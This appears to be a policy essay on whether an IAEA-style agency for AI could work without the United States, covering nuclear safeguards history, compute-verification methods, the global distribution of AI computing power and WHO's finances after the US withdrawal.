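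Countries without nuclear weapons have complained about this inequality ever since, with some justification. But the exemption means that the IAEA has never had to police the United States. If the United States refused to admit inspectors, the IAEA could still do almost all of its main work, but an AI agency would exist mainly to inspect American laboratories.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards start with a declaration. A state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and supplies the design of every plant that will handle it. The state must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant. Inspectors can then check during construction that the building matches the drawings, which is much easier before the pipes are covered in concrete.

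The operator then keeps accounts. For each period, it adds what came in to the opening stock, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is physically there at the end. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". If a store starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If a count finds 108 kg, someone has to explain the missing 2 kg.

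Discrepancies in nuclear material accounts often have an innocent explanation, because measurements are never exact. Measurement error matters most in plants that handle loose material such as powders and solutions. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Fuel rods at a power station are far easier to account for, since inspectors can count them.

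Seals and cameras cover the time between inspections. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot prevent them from doing so. Cameras record whether a crane moved fuel when the operator reported no movement. These devices make it harder to cheat in ways that would not show up in the accounts alone. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists several of these ways, including replacing stolen fuel with dummies and borrowing material from another plant for an inspection.

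Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count and weigh items, check seals and take samples for laboratory analysis. They may also wipe surfaces for dust, since tiny particles can reveal what a plant has been processing. They make some visits at random and at short notice. The Statute provides for access "at all times to all places and data", but under an NPT safeguards agreement routine inspectors normally go only to agreed points in declared facilities.

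At the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, analysts evaluate the state as a whole. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other sources, including news, scientific papers, trade data and tips from other governments. A database gathers open-source information twice a day, and each analyst covers a set of countries. A false declaration has to agree with all three streams to go undetected, so a state that forges its accounts could also be exposed by its purchases abroad or its scientists' publications.

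The agency draws its conclusions roughly once a year. For 2024, the IAEA had safeguards in 190 states, and its agreements with 182 of them covered all their nuclear material. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in only 75 states. This "broader conclusion" means that the agency found no sign of diversion or of anything undeclared. For most other states, it could vouch only for what they had declared. The number with the broader conclusion was still 75 in 2026, with another 63 states still being evaluated (EU, 2026).

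The agency decides how closely to look based on a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. The agency's glossary also gives estimates of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon.

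| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert it |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

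Inspectors should be able to detect a diversion in about the time it would take to convert the material into the metal parts of a bomb, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains. Otherwise the state would have a bomb before inspectors raised the alarm. The traditional targets for detection have been one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. A month is too long for the materials that can be converted fastest, because a state that had prepared everything else in advance could finish the metal parts in ten days.

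### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq had signed the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors whom the Security Council had given much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The agency had been checking whether declarations were correct but had hardly checked whether they were complete.

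In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts the protocol must report on activities such as uranium mining and nuclear research, and inspectors may visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material. The agency can reach its broader conclusion only with this extra access, but the protocol is voluntary. In 2024, more than 30 years after the discoveries in Iraq, 45 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements still had no additional protocol in force.

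In North Korea the agency caught a false declaration almost at once. Samples from 1992 indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal. It quit the IAEA in 1994. A deal with the United States that year froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring, but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

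The sampling had worked, and the case strengthened the argument for the wider access that the Additional Protocol later provided. But no inspection technique helps against a state that is willing to leave the NPT. The treaty still allows a country to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests.

Iran's case best shows how much inspectors depend on Washington. After Iran's secret nuclear work was exposed in 2002, the IAEA's board referred the country to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and unusually intrusive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. European governments stayed in, but they could not protect their companies from American penalties, so Iran did not get the trade it had bargained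 for. Iran began to exceed the limits, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and removed monitoring cameras in 2022.

The IAEA also still had older, unresolved questions about man-made uranium particles it had found at three undeclared places in Iran, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, where its staff had used their wider access rights in 2019 and 2020. At the board's request, it produced a full assessment, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

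Iran then passed a law restricting cooperation with the agency. At the time of the attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran and the agency agreed in September on steps to resume inspections. In November the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites, but still needed access to the bombed facilities and to the enriched uranium, whose status needed "urgently to be addressed". The agency's traditional target is to check such material every month, but five months had passed without a check.

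Sanctions on Iran led to a deal that put more IAEA inspectors into Iranian plants. The bombing of 2025, by contrast, damaged the plants but left the agency knowing less about the most important nuclear material. The United States and Israel then went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026.

### The American walkout of 1982

The United States has suspended its participation in the IAEA once, over a dispute that had little to do with safeguards. In June 1981 Israel bombed a research reactor in Iraq, an attack the United States condemned. Iraq and its supporters tried to punish Israel by having its IAEA membership rights suspended. They failed, and on 24 September 1982, the last afternoon of that year's General Conference, Iraq moved instead to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials.

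The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983) describes a motion that initially failed on a tied vote of 40 to 40. The delegate from Madagascar then said he had been in the room and wanted to vote yes. On the advice of the agency's legal director, the president of the conference allowed it. The Americans appealed against the ruling and lost by 37 votes to 40, and the motion carried by 41 to 40. The British, American and Italian delegations left. The American delegate, Davis, announced that his government would reassess its support for the agency.

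The United States cut back its presence in Vienna and stopped paying its contributions to the agency. In November 1982, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the UN General Assembly that renewed American participation was "vitally important". The United States returned in February 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel remained a full member.

The conference closed the same day it rejected Israel's credentials, so Israel lost its seat for only a few hours. The United States stayed away for about five months and returned with the assurance it wanted. It pays a quarter of the IAEA's budget, so it can bargain effectively by staying away even briefly.

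The episode is weaker evidence of whether the agency could operate permanently without the United States, because five months is too short for a member to lose its vote over unpaid dues, let alone for the agency to lose much of its staff. Inspections in other countries were based on those countries' own agreements with the IAEA, which remained in force whatever the United States did. In the same speech, Blix said safeguards covered about 98 per cent of nuclear power plants outside the nuclear-weapon states.

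### What the system depends on

The IAEA depends first on a material that inspectors can measure. Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes specialised plants that leave physical traces. In the 1940s American planners also counted on uranium being scarce, but that advantage faded as miners found more of it and some suppliers sold it without safeguards, as South Africa did in a large sale to France in 1963. Weapons-grade material is still hard to make, and it can still be measured by weight. It is much less clear whether computer chips could play the same role for AI.

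The IAEA's work is also easier because most countries do not want nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, Fischer estimated that 40 to 50 nations could build a simple bomb and thought that politics held them back more than technology did. Some had allies that promised to defend them with nuclear weapons, and for many of them that ally was the United States. Di Sario reports that Poland, Japan and South Korea are now considering nuclear weapons of their own as American guarantees lose credibility. The United States therefore supports the system through its defence guarantees as well as its dues and its seat on the board.

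Governments also agreed on the danger. Wasil points out that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown it before negotiations on the Statute began, whereas experts still disagree about when and how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe.

Above all, both superpowers wanted the system to work. From the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries, including their own allies. According to Fischer, their cooperation after 1963 kept Cold War disputes out of the agency's meetings. The United States still finds the agency useful. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the agency's board that November thanked its staff for their work in Iran and asked for a "clear and comprehensive mandate" for further inspections. Two months later, the same administration announced that it was leaving 66 international bodies, but not the IAEA.

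The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on inspections because the inspections applied mostly to other countries. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a system of national reports and inspections much like that of the later NPT, except that it would also have covered the two superpowers. The United States and its allies rejected those controls as inadequate. The NPT, which both superpowers accepted two decades later, exempted them from inspections. An AI agency that exempted the United States and China would exempt most frontier developers.

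## What an AI agency would inspect, and how much of it lies outside the United States

Most proposals for an AI agency assume that the United States and China will both join, which avoids the problem of exemptions. The proposals differ in what inspectors would examine and in how much would be left to inspect if the United States stayed out.

### Four designs for an agency

The plan closest to the IAEA is an international inspectorate. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency that would write safeguards standards, share access to AI and its benefits, and inspect data centres. It would grow out of the AI summits and the network of national AI safety institutes, and start with trial inspections of the largest sites. Belfield wants all the main frontier states in the same forum. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI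 Compute*, notes that the wider plan includes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes another plan, in which the UN would convene the agency. That plan would start with immediate talks between the United States and China and aim for an initial agency by 2028.

Without the United States, an inspectorate would still have authority over data centres in member states. The NPT rewards countries for joining, but the inspectorate would struggle to do the same because its members would control few of the models that other countries want.

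Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body should certify countries instead of companies. Each government would license and inspect its own developers. The international body would check whether the national regulator met a common standard, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities. Members would refuse to import products that use AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialised chips.

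Any country with a good enough regulator could be certified. The scheme does not need any particular country to join, so a coalition could start it without the United States, and American companies that sell abroad would then have a reason to want their government certified. The penalty would be hard to apply to the United States, however, because members would have to shut out American products that their own economies use every day, and a threat to withhold chips means little to the country whose companies design most of them.

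In a joint laboratory, governments would do some of the research themselves. Supporters often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Lewis Ho and colleagues outlined a milder version in 2023, in which researchers from many countries would share a large computing budget and study how to make advanced models safe. They would want access to the leading models, so they would depend on American companies even if the American government did not take part. The same year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much stricter version, in which the laboratory would be the only place allowed to build advanced AI and its members would ban all other projects. That ban would achieve very little if it did not apply to companies in California. The research laboratory could manage better without the United States. CERN has operated since 1954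 without the United States as a member state, although many American physicists work there.

Treaty drafts that cap training impose the heaviest obligations on their members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Inspectors would stay permanently at every declared cluster of chips, an arrangement the draft compares to that in American meat plants, which cannot slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and those chips would need continued checks to confirm that they stayed off. The draft also provides for export controls and limits on cloud access for countries outside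 the agreement. These measures might hold back a small country, but they would not stop the United States, which already has the chips.

### Krawec's test of 24 IAEA tools

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that most analyses of the IAEA model stress its limits and the profound differences between nuclear technology and AI. Krawec points out that critics usually reject the model as a whole. Her study examines the narrower question of whether any of the IAEA's working tools would be useful for AI.

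She took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for a counterpart to each, both for developing models and for computing hardware. She then judged each counterpart in four ways:

- how complex it would be technically;
- whether it would need many governments or could start with one actor;
- who would be willing and able to run it;
- whether it could start within a year or would take years or decades.

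Krawec rates an AI version of the IAEA's database of open-source information as highly feasible because researchers could build it without permission from any government or developer. It would collect model announcements, research papers, patents, company disclosures and hardware shipping data, and tag them by country, company and model. Coverage would be incomplete, since companies publish only some of what they do.

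Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. States can report to the IAEA more often than their agreements require, and on more subjects, such as trade in uranium ore concentrates. AI developers already do something similar when they publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Developers could add incident reports, the results of attempts to break their safeguards, and summaries of the computing power they used, but they would still choose what to disclose. Krawec suggests that governments, particularly the US government, could encourage them by warning of legislation.

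The IAEA also requires an itemised list of the nuclear material at each plant. The AI counterpart would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, from chips and memory to cooling equipment. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low, because it would require a central body with the power to demand the list.

That rating reflects the absence of an AI agency and doesn't mean a hardware list would fail. Governments could give an agency the power to demand such lists from data centres on their own territory. An agency without the United States could therefore use all three tools. It could freely gather public information on American laboratories and receive whatever they chose to report, but it could demand hardware lists only from sites in member states.

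AI inspectors could not use the tools that measure nuclear material itself, because computing leaves no residue to sample. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the broader objection that AI capabilities have no equivalent of the material that nuclear inspectors measure. If so, a copy of the IAEA would lack the knowledge that makes the IAEA useful. The IAEA can plan its inspections around a threshold of 8 kg of plutonium, but no one knows of a comparable threshold at which an AI model becomes dangerous.

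The usual reply is to inspect computing power instead, since inspectors can measure it and, as Ansari notes, governments can restrict who gets advanced chips. Chips are in one respect easier to account for than loose nuclear material, because inspectors can count them exactly. But a count doesn't establish what the chips are being used for. If plutonium is still in a sealed store, inspectors know that nobody is making it into a bomb, whereas chips could be training a forbidden model even in full view of a camera.

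### Ways of checking, and how ready they are

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative. The table uses those ratings where they apply and current practice elsewhere.

| Means | What it can show | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip | Near-term |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are present | Usable now |
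| Power monitoring | Whether a large computing site is running | Usable now for rough detection |
| Network monitoring | What enters and leaves a cluster | Design stage |
| Attestation and metering on chips | What the chips computed, and how much | Needs years of development |
| Model evaluation | What a model can do | In use, mostly by agreement |
| Whistleblower channels | What insiders know | Usable now, with legal protection |

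A chip registry would record each advanced chip at the factory and track it until it is destroyed. Few companies would have to take part. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and only three companies make the fast memory these chips use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that key suppliers register their production facilities with a central verifier.

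The larger problem is the chips that companies have already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million were in China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Rapid growth in AI computing power would help a registry that starts late. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If that growth continued, chips made after the registry opened would provide about 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power after one year and 84 per cent after two.

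A registry can also become inaccurate when someone moves a chip. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. One remedy is to send the chip a coded challenge from a server at a known location and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

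Trade records can expose smuggling even when the chips' owners do not cooperate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. IAEA analysts look for the same kind of mismatch between two countries' accounts of a shipment.

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, compare them with the registry and install their own cameras. Scher and Thiergart propose pointing the cameras at the chips to make sure that nobody adds, removes or alters any between visits. But inspections are labour-intensive. Ansari notes that the most demanding kind of AI audit, which combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring for active deception, is not yet feasible.

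Data centres already meter their electricity, and a long training run produces high, steady demand, but inspectors could not tell training from a climate simulation by power use alone. Researchers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy by combining power use with network and chip activity, though only in a cooperative setting. No one has systematically tested whether a developer could disguise a training run, and Ansari found no published figures on false alarms from power monitoring.

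Network monitoring is less advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a gateway that records the traffic entering and leaving a cluster so that both sides can check it later. The paper does not address which jobs an agreement should allow or whether a declared job complies.

With attestation, special circuits on a chip produce a signed statement about the work the chip has done, which an outsider can check without seeing the code. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that analysts use as the standard unit of AI computing power, already has some of the necessary parts. But Ansari reports that Nvidia's existing system does not cover jobs spread over many chips, and frontier training runs use thousands. Tamper-resistant meters that count operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to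 spread widely, so they would be common in the early to mid-2030s if work started now.

A method called proof of training relies less on special circuits. The developer saves copies of the partly trained model at intervals, with a record of the data it used. Inspectors then repeat a few stretches of the run and check that each produces the next saved copy. This can confirm that the developer described a declared run accurately, but it would not reveal an undeclared one. Ansari thinks the method still needs research.

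Inspectors can also test the model itself. The UK's AI Security Institute does this before release by agreement with developers, and EU law gives the European Commission the power to examine models. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model lacks one, because a better prompt or extra training might bring it out. Tests also cover only the models that developers hand over.

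People who work at a laboratory may know about the others. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include whistleblower protections. A secret frontier-scale project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Without the United States, an agency could still open a reporting channel, but it could not protect American employees from being dismissed or prosecuted for using it.

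Companies object that inspection would expose their secrets, and they have blocked inspections on these grounds before. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. AI developers also worry about theft, since a thief who copied a model's weights would have the whole product, and an inspector's device on the network could give a thief a way in.

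There are several ways to limit this risk. Belfield would inspect only the largest clusters, and Krawec would keep hardware lists confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations. To verify a training run, Yonadav Shavit has suggested that the developer and the inspectors rerun parts of it on a neutral cluster that both trust. Ansari argues that equipment need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces, which is how the IAEA's seals work.

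These replies are reasonable, but the methods that would reveal the least about a company's work are also the least ready. Inspectors and cameras can go into a data centre today, but they see much that the company would like to hide. Attestation would show inspectors much less, but it is years away, and Nvidia, an American company, would probably have to build it into its chips. An agency without the United States would therefore have to start with the more intrusive methods.

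### What an inspector could see of one training run

A developer training a model with 5×10^26 operations, 50 times the EU threshold, would need about 145,000 H100 chips to finish in 100 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at full speed and might deliver 4×10^14 in practice. At the lower rate, the training takes 1.25×10^12 chip-seconds, which is divided by the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days to get the number of chips.

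Whether the run would be legal depends on the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten list the caps in four proposals from 2025, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre:

| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | The example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | 10^22 | Banned |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Not specified | Banned |
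| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Needs a licence |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Needs a licence |

Miotti and colleagues would also limit a cluster's speed to 10^19 operations a second. The 145,000 chips together could do more than ten times that. A cluster at the limit would need at least 19 months for the same run, which would give inspectors more time to notice and stop it.

The site would be hard to miss from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so 145,000 would draw roughly 145 megawatts, as much as about 120,000 American homes. All of that electricity turns into heat, and the equipment needed to remove it makes a data centre recognisable. A building for 10,000 H100s would cover only about 2,000 square metres but need an array of cooling towers. Few American commercial buildings close to that size have even one. In one test, a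 program that searches satellite pictures for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

An agency without the United States could use satellites to watch data centres in Tennessee or Texas, because observing a country from space doesn't require its permission. The images would show that a site existed and roughly how large it was, but not whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. The agency would need help from American utilities to get power records, and the owner's consent to inspect anything inside the building.

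Inspectors with full access could do something like the IAEA's material accounting. They would calculate the most work the cluster could have done from the number of chips and how long they were present, then subtract the jobs the developer had declared and look at what was left. Two per cent of the work in this example is 10^25 operations, enough for a separate model at the EU threshold. Inspectors would struggle to measure usage that accurately in a cluster where chips fail and jobs restart all the time, much as the IAEA struggles with large plutonium plants.

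A developer who wanted to hide the run could spread it over 15 sites, each with fewer than 10,000 chips. The sites would have to exchange data constantly, which is slow over ordinary internet connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way across continents, but those are far smaller than frontier models. The developer could instead use a single site with 10,000 chips, but the run would take almost four years and the model would be badly out of date by the end.

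The chips might not be difficult to obtain. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million of the chips already made may have no traceable owner, which is enough for almost seven runs of this size at once. They cannot rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100s, though they think a site that large would be difficult to conceal. The example run needs almost 50% more chips than that.

Efficiency gains weaken this protection. If better methods cut the number of operations needed to a tenth, the hidden site with 10,000 chips would finish in about 145 days instead of four years. An agency could lower its threshold to keep up, but it would then have to watch many more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A 0.1-megawatt site, with about 100 H100s, fits into a 12-metre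 container and looks like any other air-conditioned building. The IAEA has never faced this problem, because a bomb still takes kilograms of plutonium.

A fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models, because the computing power behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. Ansari notes that some experts want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 for this reason. An agency would need to revise its thresholds often, perhaps every year, and members would have to agree each time.

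*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to check compliance with limits on AI research. Such limits could slow gains in efficiency. A developer might test forbidden ideas on a small secret cluster and then use a large monitored one for the full training run. Inspectors would therefore review training runs on monitored clusters for new methods. This could work for a while, but companies would have to show inspectors the methods they most want to keep from competitors.

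Another objection is that trained models are easy to copy. Training takes months and a huge data centre, but someone can copy the resulting files, the model's weights, in hours and run the model on far fewer chips. The usual answer is to inspect before and during training, when the model still depends on a site that inspectors can find. Scher and Thiergart add that both sides could monitor traffic in and out of the data centre, which would make it harder to take the weights out unnoticed.

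A company can also build on another model without crossing the threshold, either by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs or by improving an existing model with extra training. It can also let a finished model compute for longer on each question. An agency that inspected only large training runs would miss all of this, so it would also need to evaluate models. If anyone can download a model, the agency could evaluate it without the developer's permission.

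### Computing capacity by country

The 145,000 chips in the example are less than 1 per cent of the world's stock, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Many countries could host such a run, but most of the capacity is in the United States.

The best recent figures come from customs records, which are useful because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. Epoch AI used these records to estimate in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new capacity rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* forecasts 2031 shares of 15 per cent for China, 5 per cent for Europe and 11 per cent for the rest of the world outside the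 United States.

| Measure | Within reach, with China | Within reach, without China |
|---|---|---|
| Installed since 2022 | 28% | 18% |
| New in the first half of 2026 | 22% | About 12%, if China's share was still about 10% |
| Forecast for 2031 | 31% | 16% |

An agency that included every country except the United States could therefore inspect a little over a quarter of the world's AI computing power, or less than a fifth if China stayed out too. These are upper limits, because they assume every other country joins. Even the smaller share is a lot of hardware. Eighteen per cent of Stanford HAI's total is about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, enough for 21 of the example runs at the same time.

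Recent American gains worsen the agency's position. Sales are growing so fast that new chips soon outnumber old ones, so each country's share of all chips will move towards its share of the latest sales. The 2031 forecast assumes that China's share will recover, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

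Figures for China are less certain than the rest. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker. An older dataset of known clusters put China's share at 15 per cent in May 2025, but the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in such data are lower bounds. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Chinese membership would help an agency find these chips if the government let inspectors look for them.

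China would also bring in DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other leading developers outside the United States. Including these developers would matter more than the ten percentage points of computing power China would add. Without China or the United States, the agency would mostly inspect data centres that run models developed elsewhere.

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They have data centres in many countries, and a host government can admit inspectors to a building on its territory whoever owns it. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which Epoch AI's smuggling estimates leave out because they count only chips that entered China. A member state could therefore give the agency access to some of the computing power that American companies own and Chinese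 companies rent, even if neither country joined.

The value of that access would depend on what the companies do there. They could keep training at home and use foreign sites only to serve customers, in which case inspectors abroad could examine only finished models. The largest planned sites outside the United States might change this. Epoch AI's 2025 list of clusters includes plans for a 3-gigawatt site in South Korea, 1-gigawatt sites in France and India, and a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that American companies would help to run. The Abu Dhabi campus alone could power more than 30 of the example runs. The host government could require inspections before letting the site open, but the US government could respond by refusing to license the chips.

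## The World Health Organization after the US withdrawal

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, writes medical standards, watches for outbreaks and helps countries respond to them. In January 2025 the United States, its largest funder, announced that it was leaving. WHO's members must report dangerous outbreaks, but its staff can enter a country only if the government lets them in. The US withdrawal is therefore good evidence of how an AI agency's money, staff and shared information would be affected by the absence of the United States, but poor evidence of how its inspections would be.

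### Two notices and an unpaid bill

President Trump first gave notice of withdrawal in July 2020, complaining about WHO's handling of Covid-19 and its closeness to China. The exit would have taken effect a year later, but President Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. Trump signed a new order on 20 January 2025, and WHO received the formal letter that week, as Ahmad reported in *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump’s Decision* (2025). The United States has considered itself out of WHO since 22 January 2026.

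WHO considers the United States a member until it pays what it owes, as Gian Luca Burci, formerly WHO's chief lawyer, explained in Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid its dues for the current financial year in full. It gave the notice but did not pay for 2024 or 2025. Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* puts the debt at around $260 million. In May 2026 the other members agreed, without debate, to suspend the American vote in the World Health Assembly, their annual meeting, from May 2027 if the debt was still unpaid.

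Refusing to recognise the US withdrawal is more useful than taking away the country's vote, because it makes returning easy. Losing a vote is little punishment for a country that no longer attends. When seven Soviet-bloc countries announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving, WHO listed them as "inactive members". A few years later it let them return for a fraction of their unpaid dues, without having to join again. A later American administration could bring the United States back in the same way.

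### The money and the staff

The United States provided about 18 per cent of WHO's funding, according to Fidelity's *WHO proposing to cut jobs and slash budget by a fifth*, but some programmes relied on US money far more. Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* reports that the United States supplied 34 per cent of the money for health emergencies in 2024–25, about half the money for tuberculosis and 75 per cent of the money for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases.

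WHO lost income from both assessed contributions, which are members' compulsory dues, and voluntary contributions, which are gifts that donors usually reserve for a particular purpose. In WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025), the Director-General cut the dues he expected for those two years from $1,148 million to $887 million. The United States also cancelled $259 million in voluntary contributions that WHO had not yet spent, including $100 million for emergencies. WHO forecast a $317 million shortfall for salaries by the end of 2025. It restricted travel, froze some purchases and stopped replacing retiring staff, but this saved only about $148 million.

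WHO then cut its base budget for 2026–27 from a planned $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. The base budget covers WHO's regular work, while emergency appeals, polio and a few special programmes have separate budgets. The 21 per cent cut given in most accounts somewhat overstates the fall, because the $5.3 billion was a planned increase. The base budget for 2024–25 was just under $5 billion, and WHO spent only $4.23 billion of it, about the same as the new budget, according to WHO's *Executive Overview* of its results. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, May 2026) reported a $420 million gap in funding for the new budget. If WHO cannot close that gap, its base spending will fall by about a tenth.

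WHO's staff shrank faster than its spending. It had 9,401 employees in January 2025 and expected to have 7,360 by June 2026, a fall of 22 per cent. One reason is that dues are among the few funds WHO can spend as it likes, and it spends most of its flexible money on staff. A gift for polio vaccines can't pay an influenza specialist's salary, so losing a dollar of dues did more harm to WHO's expertise than losing a dollar of earmarked aid.

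The WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) describes the American withdrawal as aggravating an existing financial crisis. Germany and Britain also contributed to the crisis by cutting health aid. According to Think Global Health, 46 other members failed to pay their 2025 dues within the year, although the United States accounted for three-quarters of the unpaid money.

Several sources filled part of the gap:

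- **Members' dues.** In 2022 members had agreed to raise dues in steps until they covered half of the core budget. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that they approved another 20 per cent increase in May 2025. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, credits the higher dues with preventing a more severe shock, according to UN News (2026).
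- **New pledges.** Governments promised $170 million at the 2025 Assembly, where Mongolia and Cambodia were first-time donors, Health Policy Watch reported. Switzerland pledged $80 million for 2025–28.
- **China.** Beijing promised an extra $500 million over five years. At $100 million a year, that is less than the roughly $130 million a year in dues that the United States left unpaid, before counting any American voluntary money.
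- **The Gates Foundation.** It is now WHO's largest single funder, so a good deal of private American money stayed after the government left.

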